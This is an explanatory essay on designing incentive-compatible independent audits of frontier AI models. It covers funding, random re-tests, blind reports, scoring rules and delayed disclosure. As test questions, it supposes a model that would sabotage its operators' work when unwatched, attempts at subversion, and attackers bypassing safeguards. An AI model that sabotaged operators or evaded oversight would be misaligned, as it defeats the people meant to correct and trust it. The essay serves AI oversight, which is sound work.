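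The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, sums up its objection in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR's inquiry at OpenAI shows why the distinction matters. The team was inside the building but got usable evidence only after checking how complete OpenAI's chosen transcripts were. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch, as quoted by EconoTimes, that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

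In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research wants each assessment to start from a specific safety claim by the company, which the evaluator then tries to verify or refute. At OpenAI, one of the claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear counterexample would refute it, so an evaluator would find it harder to use vague wording to avoid a conclusion than if OpenAI had asked for a general impression of the risks. But the company still chooses which claims to make, and it can leave out one that it expects to fail.

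*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disagreements. An evaluator that publishes whenever it is ready can drop an awkward finding without anyone knowing. A fixed schedule would make a missing report easier to notice, because readers can ask why a report due on 1 April hasn't appeared. Quarterly reports would also build the record of past claims needed for an error test, provided the claims were precise enough to turn out wrong.

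## An audit scheme designed against shading, worked through

A fixed schedule makes silence easier to notice, but it does little about the other pressures on an evaluator. A scheme meant to counter them all needs several parts, and each part has a cost and can fail. Suppose an AI company plans to release a model in March, and a regulator first wants answers to three questions:

- What is the bypass rate, meaning the share of 500 dangerous requests that a skilled attacker can get the model to answer within a day? Informed people expect 20%.
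- How likely is it that somebody will publish a way around the safeguards within 90 days of release?
- Would the model sabotage its operators' work if it believed nobody was watching?

Another organisation can re-test the bypass rate, and everyone will know by June whether anyone has published a way around the safeguards, but we may never learn the answer about sabotage. The release and its costs and rewards are hypothetical.

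### Who picks the evaluators and who pays them

The company neither chooses nor pays its evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay them instead. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the leading AI companies would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their investment in general-purpose AI. For the top companies, that came to $10 million to $50 million each.

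In January the fund draws three evaluators at random from a list of qualified organisations, so a reputation for leniency doesn't win an evaluator work and the company can't shop for a mild report. Someone still has to judge who qualifies. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) address a similar problem in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, where they sort candidates for designing tests in two steps using nine criteria. Without a filter like this, the draw could assign biologists to test hacking skills. But if only four organisations qualify for the three places, each has a 75% chance of selection, and a company that wanted friendly evaluators would know which organisations to court.

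A regulator could instead assign the evaluators and match them better to the work. The evaluators would then depend on officials, who may have their own preferred answer.

Each evaluator stays with the company for three years and then has to leave. The fixed term gives it time to learn the company's systems and prevents the company from dropping it for a harsh report. Its staff may also make friends at the company, which is why Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate. Staff can still hope for a job at the company, so the scheme needs a waiting period before such moves, which will put off some recruits. Staff who used to work for an AI company may also own shares in it that they can't yet sell. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, so the fund would keep those people off the team evaluating that company.

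If each evaluation and each re-test costs $2 million, and each report has a 20% chance of being re-tested, the March release will cost the fund $7.2 million on average. One company's contribution would pay for one to six such releases a year. That is small compared with what Anthropic plans to spend on its arrangement with Accenture.

Pooling the money protects an evaluator from pressure by one company but not by the whole industry. Koivula and Tlaie model their scheme on the German inspection bodies known as TÜV, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. An owner whose boiler exploded could lose his factory, so he had good reason to want a strict inspector. An AI company may bear little of the harm its model does to others, and companies that could leave the fund might jointly press it for lenient evaluations.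 A compulsory levy would remove the threat of leaving. Koivula and Tlaie also want liability laws, and insurance discounts for companies that undergo credible evaluations, which would make each company's position more like the boiler owner's.

### Re-testing one report in five

An evaluator might still gain from shading. Suppose that a slanted report is worth $1 million to it in future jobs, grants or publicity. The fund re-tests 20% of reports, chosen at random after filing, and a re-test exposes shading half of the time. The evaluator then has a 10% chance of exposure, so the penalty has to exceed $10 million. In general,

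penalty > gain from shading / (share of reports re-tested × chance that a re-test exposes shading).

| Share of reports re-tested | Chance that a re-test exposes shading | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | $40 million |
| 20% | 50% | $10 million |
| 20% | 90% | $5.6 million |
| 50% | 50% | $4 million |
| 100% | 90% | $1.1 million |

A nonprofit with a few dozen staff can't pay $10 million. If a $2 million fine would bankrupt it, a larger one adds no deterrence. The fund could also end the evaluator's three-year term early, but the evaluator would lose only the difference between what the rest of the term is worth and what it could earn elsewhere. Reducing the gain from shading may be easier. If random assignment and pooled pay cut that gain to $200,000, a $2 million penalty is enough.

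Re-tests will sometimes flag honest reports. If they wrongly flag 10% of the honest reports they check, shading raises the chance of a flag by only 40 percentage points, and the penalty has to rise to $12.5 million. An honest evaluator would then lose $250,000 per report on average, which its fee would have to cover. It would also be tempted to report whatever it expected the re-test to show. The re-testers shouldn't see the original report or the company's conclusion, because they too might adjust their findings to match.

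The company has to keep an unchanged copy of the tested model, so that later repairs don't affect the re-test.

### Three reports filed blind

Each of the three evaluators has eight weeks and files a report with the fund before seeing the others' work or the company's own conclusion, so none of them can copy. They can still review the company's argument after filing, as METR did for Anthropic, and because their reports are already on file, it will be clear whether the argument changed their minds.

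Filing reports blind triples the cost of testing, and evaluators may waste days on something the company's engineers could have explained in a minute. Evaluators can therefore ask the company technical questions, as long as it doesn't reveal its conclusion. But the field is so small that an evaluator may still hear the conclusion in casual conversation.

Suppose the three tests put the bypass rate at 50%, 60% and 70%, for an average of 60%. If each finding is as reliable as the expected answer of 20%, and the evaluators' errors are unrelated, the best estimate gives all four numbers equal weight:

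(50 + 60 + 70 + 20) / 4 = 50.

Honest evaluators would report 35, 40 and 45. These average only 40 because the expected answer gets half the weight when it should get a quarter. If the evaluators herd as in the forecasting model, their reports average 30.

A fund that knew the reports were honest could correct their average by multiplying its distance from 20 by 1.5, which gives 50. The same correction goes wrong if the evaluators were doing something else:

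| What the evaluators file | Average | Estimate after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Herding reports | 30 | 35 |
| Honest reports | 40 | 50 |
| Contest reports | 44.7 | 57 |
| Raw findings | 60 | 80 |

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that a simple average of forecasts from people competing for a prize can be more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. That happens here, where the contest average of 44.7 is closer to 50 than the honest average of 40. But the honest average gives exactly the right answer once the fund corrects it, and better methods of combining forecasts make corrections of this kind.

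The fund can avoid guessing by asking each evaluator to file its finding separately from its best estimate. It then pools the findings and compares the result with a threshold it wrote down in January. The evaluators publish their findings and the fund issues the verdict, so no evaluator has to decide alone whether to call the model dangerous. Each evaluator can add a signed comment later, because a number leaves out much of what an evaluator learns.

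Evaluators could still slant the findings through their choice of tests or by stopping early, so the fund should fix the list of requests and the computing budget in advance. The evaluators may also share errors. If half of each evaluator's error variance came from a common cause, such as faulty software that all three used, the best estimate would fall from 50 to 44. If their errors were identical, it would be 40, the same as with a single evaluator.

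A company could also block the findings but allow the verdict to be published, as Anthropic largely did with METR's November assessment. METR found it hard even to describe some of the redactions without revealing secrets. The scheme would let a company keep sensitive findings from the public, but never from the fund or the re-testers.

### Scoring evaluators by their errors

By June the fund has something to score the evaluators against. How it does so affects what they reported in the first place.

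If the fund judges talent by the findings it infers from reports, an evaluator with a finding of 60 and a best estimate of 40 will be tempted to report 30, as in the forecasting model. Suppose the fund instead promises to look only at the squared difference between the report and the truth. The evaluator then does best by reporting its honest estimate of 40. With the same standard deviations as before (20 points each for common opinion and the finding), the expected squared error is 200 for a report of 40, 300 for 30 and 600 for 60.

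As Ottaviani and Sørensen stress, the fund has to make its promise in advance. Once the truth is known, the fund will want to break it, because working back from the reports to the findings is a better way to learn which evaluators are skilled and worth hiring again. Evaluators who foresee this will go back to shading, so the contract has to set both pay and reappointment by formula. It can't bind journalists, donors or future employers, who will still judge talent however they like.

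A squared-error rule is also weak against outside rewards, because it deducts almost nothing for a small departure from honesty. Suppose an evaluator gains $50,000 for every point it takes off the bypass rate, and the fund re-tests 20% of reports and deducts $10,000 for each squared point of error. The evaluator does best by shading the rate by 12.5 points. Raising the deduction to $62,500 would cut the shading to 2 points, but an honest evaluator would then lose $2.5 million per report on average. Scoring can remove an evaluator's wish to look talented, but random assignment and pooled pay have to address the outside reward.

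The 90-day forecast is a probability, so the fund scores it as

score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if somebody publishes a way around the safeguards and 0 if nobody does. An evaluator that believes the chance is 80% gets its highest expected score by saying 80%. If the company changes the safeguards before the 90 days are up, the fund cancels the forecast, since a good warning would otherwise look like a mistake.

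### A prize that goes by lottery

If the fund gave $500,000 to the best forecaster, the scores might be more exciting, but an evaluator could improve its chance of winning by exaggerating. Suppose one evaluator believes there is an 80% chance that somebody will publish a way around the safeguards, and its only rival says 90%. If the first evaluator reports 80%, it wins only if nobody publishes one, which it thinks is 20% likely. If it reports 95%, it wins if somebody does, which it thinks is 80% likely.

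Witkowski and colleagues quote a real contestant who reasoned this way, Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the entry with the best chance of a prize. The same problem arises with numerical estimates, and changing how the scores are ranked can't solve it. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner, honesty can't always be a forecaster's single best choice.

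Their solution is to let the scores determine each forecaster's chance of winning. With n forecasters,

chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

Everyone starts with an equal chance, and a better score raises it. An evaluator can't affect its rivals' scores, so it does best by making its own expected score as high as possible, and it does that by being honest. For the evaluator that believes 80%, the chances of winning are:

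| What it forecasts | Prize for the best score | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% (exaggerated) | 80% | 49.4% |

Honest reporting raises an evaluator's chance of winning the lottery by only about one percentage point, worth less than $6,000 here. That is enough to cancel the contest's own incentive to shade, but not to outweigh a large outside reward for shading. The prize will also often go to the less accurate evaluator, which a public body may find hard to explain.

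The fund can hold a lottery on each claim and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This picks the better evaluator more reliably as the number of claims grows. If the better of two evaluators has a 55% chance of winning each lottery, it wins the prize 69% of the time with 25 claims, 84% with 101 and 98% with 401. This version requires unrelated claims, but claims about a single model are usually related. For the March release, the fund should draw one claim at random and hold a lottery on it, which rewards honesty even if the claims are related.

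### Questions that nobody can check

The error rule and the lottery don't work for the sabotage question because the fund may never have an outcome to score. *Peer prediction* instead pays each evaluator according to how well its report predicts another evaluator's.

Simply paying evaluators to agree wouldn't work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of people who earn money when their labels for a picture match. Somebody who recognises an Iberian lynx will write "lynx", because few others will know the species. An evaluator that had found a subtle kind of sabotage would likewise leave it out of its report.

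Peer prediction uses the fact that an evaluator's own finding changes what it should expect others to find. Suppose 20% of models like this one would commit sabotage, and an evaluator's test raises an alarm for 80% of those and 20% of the rest. If an evaluator's test raises an alarm, it should expect a 50% chance that another evaluator's test did too. If its test raises no alarm, that chance is about 24%. The fund therefore treats a report of "alarm" as a forecast of 50% and a report of "no alarm" as a forecast of 24%, and scores the forecast against what another evaluator reported.

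An evaluator expects to score higher by reporting honestly if the others do too. If its tests raise an alarm, it expects 0.75 for reporting the alarm and 0.68 for hiding it. If they don't, it expects 0.82 for saying so and 0.75 for lying. Honest evaluators score about 0.80 on average. But if all evaluators always report "no alarm", each scores about 0.94, so the scheme would pay them more than it would for honest reports, and they would also save the cost of testing.

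*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows why this is hard to fix. Students who grade one another's essays can coordinate on something easy to see, such as spelling, instead of reading for quality. A payment rule that uses only their grades can't tell which they did, so it can't guarantee that honest grading pays everyone best. AI evaluators could coordinate in the same way on the company's reputation or system card.

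In an online experiment that Lehmann describes, players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and people on a flat fee were more truthful. Coordinating was unusually easy because the game was simple, people played it repeatedly, and honest answers took no effort to find. *Reciprocal scoring*, a related method in which people predict another group's median forecast, did better. In a trial with 1,284 online participants, it produced significantly more accurate forecasts than asking without any reward for accuracy. But those participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate panel of proven forecasters, whom they may have trusted more than themselves, and three AI evaluators have no such panel to predict.

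The Bayesian Truth Serum asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of everyone else's. Most studies of it simply told participants that honesty would earn them the most, which works surprisingly well. In one study, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77%, while those also told that honesty would earn them the most said 47%. People who donated for real gave 44%. An evaluator with legal advice would ask to see the scoring formula instead of taking that claim on trust. Lehmann reviews more than 25 of these methods and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of them yet for science, policy or business.

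For the sabotage question, the fund is better off paying a flat fee and randomly selecting some reports for a deeper study. Gao and colleagues found that comparing some reports with those of a trusted assessor, and paying a constant amount for the rest, gives people a stronger reason to be honest than peer prediction does. It also needs fewer checks than the peer-prediction methods they tested. The trusted assessor can make mistakes as long as the mistakes aren't biased in one direction. For sabotage, the deeper study might involve six months with the company's training records, though the people doing it would still have to use judgement.

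The fund can still ask each evaluator to predict what the others will report, without paying for the prediction. These predictions would record the expected answer, which somebody will need later to run an error test.

Even a perfect scoring rule fails for the worst outcomes. Lehmann points out that experts won't care about a reward that arrives after a global catastrophe. An evaluator that can collect its reward only if the catastrophe doesn't happen has an incentive to report the probability of catastrophe as zero.

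### When to publish how evaluators worked

If the fund also published everything the evaluators did, including their notes and abandoned lines of enquiry, it could encourage them to conform. Prat (2005), in *The wrong kind of transparency*, shows that people who rely on an expert always benefit from seeing the results of his decisions. But when they can see the decisions themselves, he may ignore what he knows and do what a clever expert would be expected to do.

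Prat's 2004 working paper has an example of a fund manager choosing between safe and high-tech shares, which also applies to evaluators. Suppose a model's main weakness is equally likely to be ordinary misuse or hidden sabotage, and an evaluator has time to investigate only one. Half of all evaluators are skilled. If the weakness is sabotage, a skilled evaluator's early findings always point to it. In all other cases, early findings are no better than a coin toss.

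An evaluator that follows its early findings will be right five times in eight. If readers learn only whether it was right, they put the chance that it is skilled at 60% after a success and 40% after a failure, so it follows its findings. If they also see what it pursued, they would judge an evaluator that followed its findings like this:

| What it pursued | Chance it is skilled, if right | Chance it is skilled, if wrong |
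|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 67% | 50% |
| Misuse | 50% | 0% |

If the weakness is sabotage, pursuing sabotage earns 67% and pursuing misuse earns nothing. If the weakness is misuse, both choices earn 50%. Every evaluator therefore pursues sabotage, whatever its early findings suggest. Evaluators are right only half the time, and readers learn nothing about which evaluators are skilled.

This happens only when one kind of finding is much better evidence of skill than the other. If skilled evaluators also recognised misuse at least 75% of the time, they could act on their findings while readers watched, and openness would help readers identify the skilled evaluators. Openness is also safer when the outcome is more likely to become public, because an evaluator that only pretends to have an impressive finding is more likely to be exposed. Prat concludes that an expert's actions shouldn't be revealed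 before their consequences.

At release, the fund therefore publishes the three findings without saying which evaluator produced which. It adds the names and working papers in June, after the re-tests and the 90 days. For the sabotage question, which may never have an outcome, it waits until the three-year terms end. The fund and the re-testers can see the working papers from the start, but the fund has to ignore them when it reappoints evaluators. Ignoring them will be hard, because in Prat's model the promise not to look matters most when looking would reveal the most about skill.

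Delay keeps careless work hidden for months and makes evaluators wait for public credit. Insiders will probably guess who found what, since there are only three evaluators. Prat's real-world evidence is also only suggestive. One study found that US pension funds, whose clients discuss strategy with the managers, earned less than mutual funds, whose investors mostly see returns, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

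### Which of these features exist now

Existing standards, company terms and laws contain parts of this scheme:

| Feature | In current rules? |
|---|---|
| Somebody other than the company chooses the evaluator | No. Illinois leaves the choice to the developer, though the draft SAFE AI Act would send in government evaluators |
| Pooled pay | No. METR and Transluce take no fee, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
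| Terms of several years | Partly. Anthropic and Accenture plan five years of investment, but OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months |
| Random re-tests with penalties | No known example |
| Several evaluators on the same question | Partly. The open letter asks for more than one organisation, but they may study different things |
| Reports filed before seeing the company's conclusion | No known example |
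| Findings published apart from verdicts | Partly. METR and Transluce can describe what they had to leave out |
| A fixed error rule or a prize lottery | No known example |
| Working papers published only after the outcome | No known example. Companies redact or delay reports for other reasons |

Some of the missing features need no new law. For example, two evaluators assessing the same company could agree to exchange sealed estimates before reading its risk report. Random assignment and penalties would need a law, because a company could refuse to join a voluntary scheme that included them.
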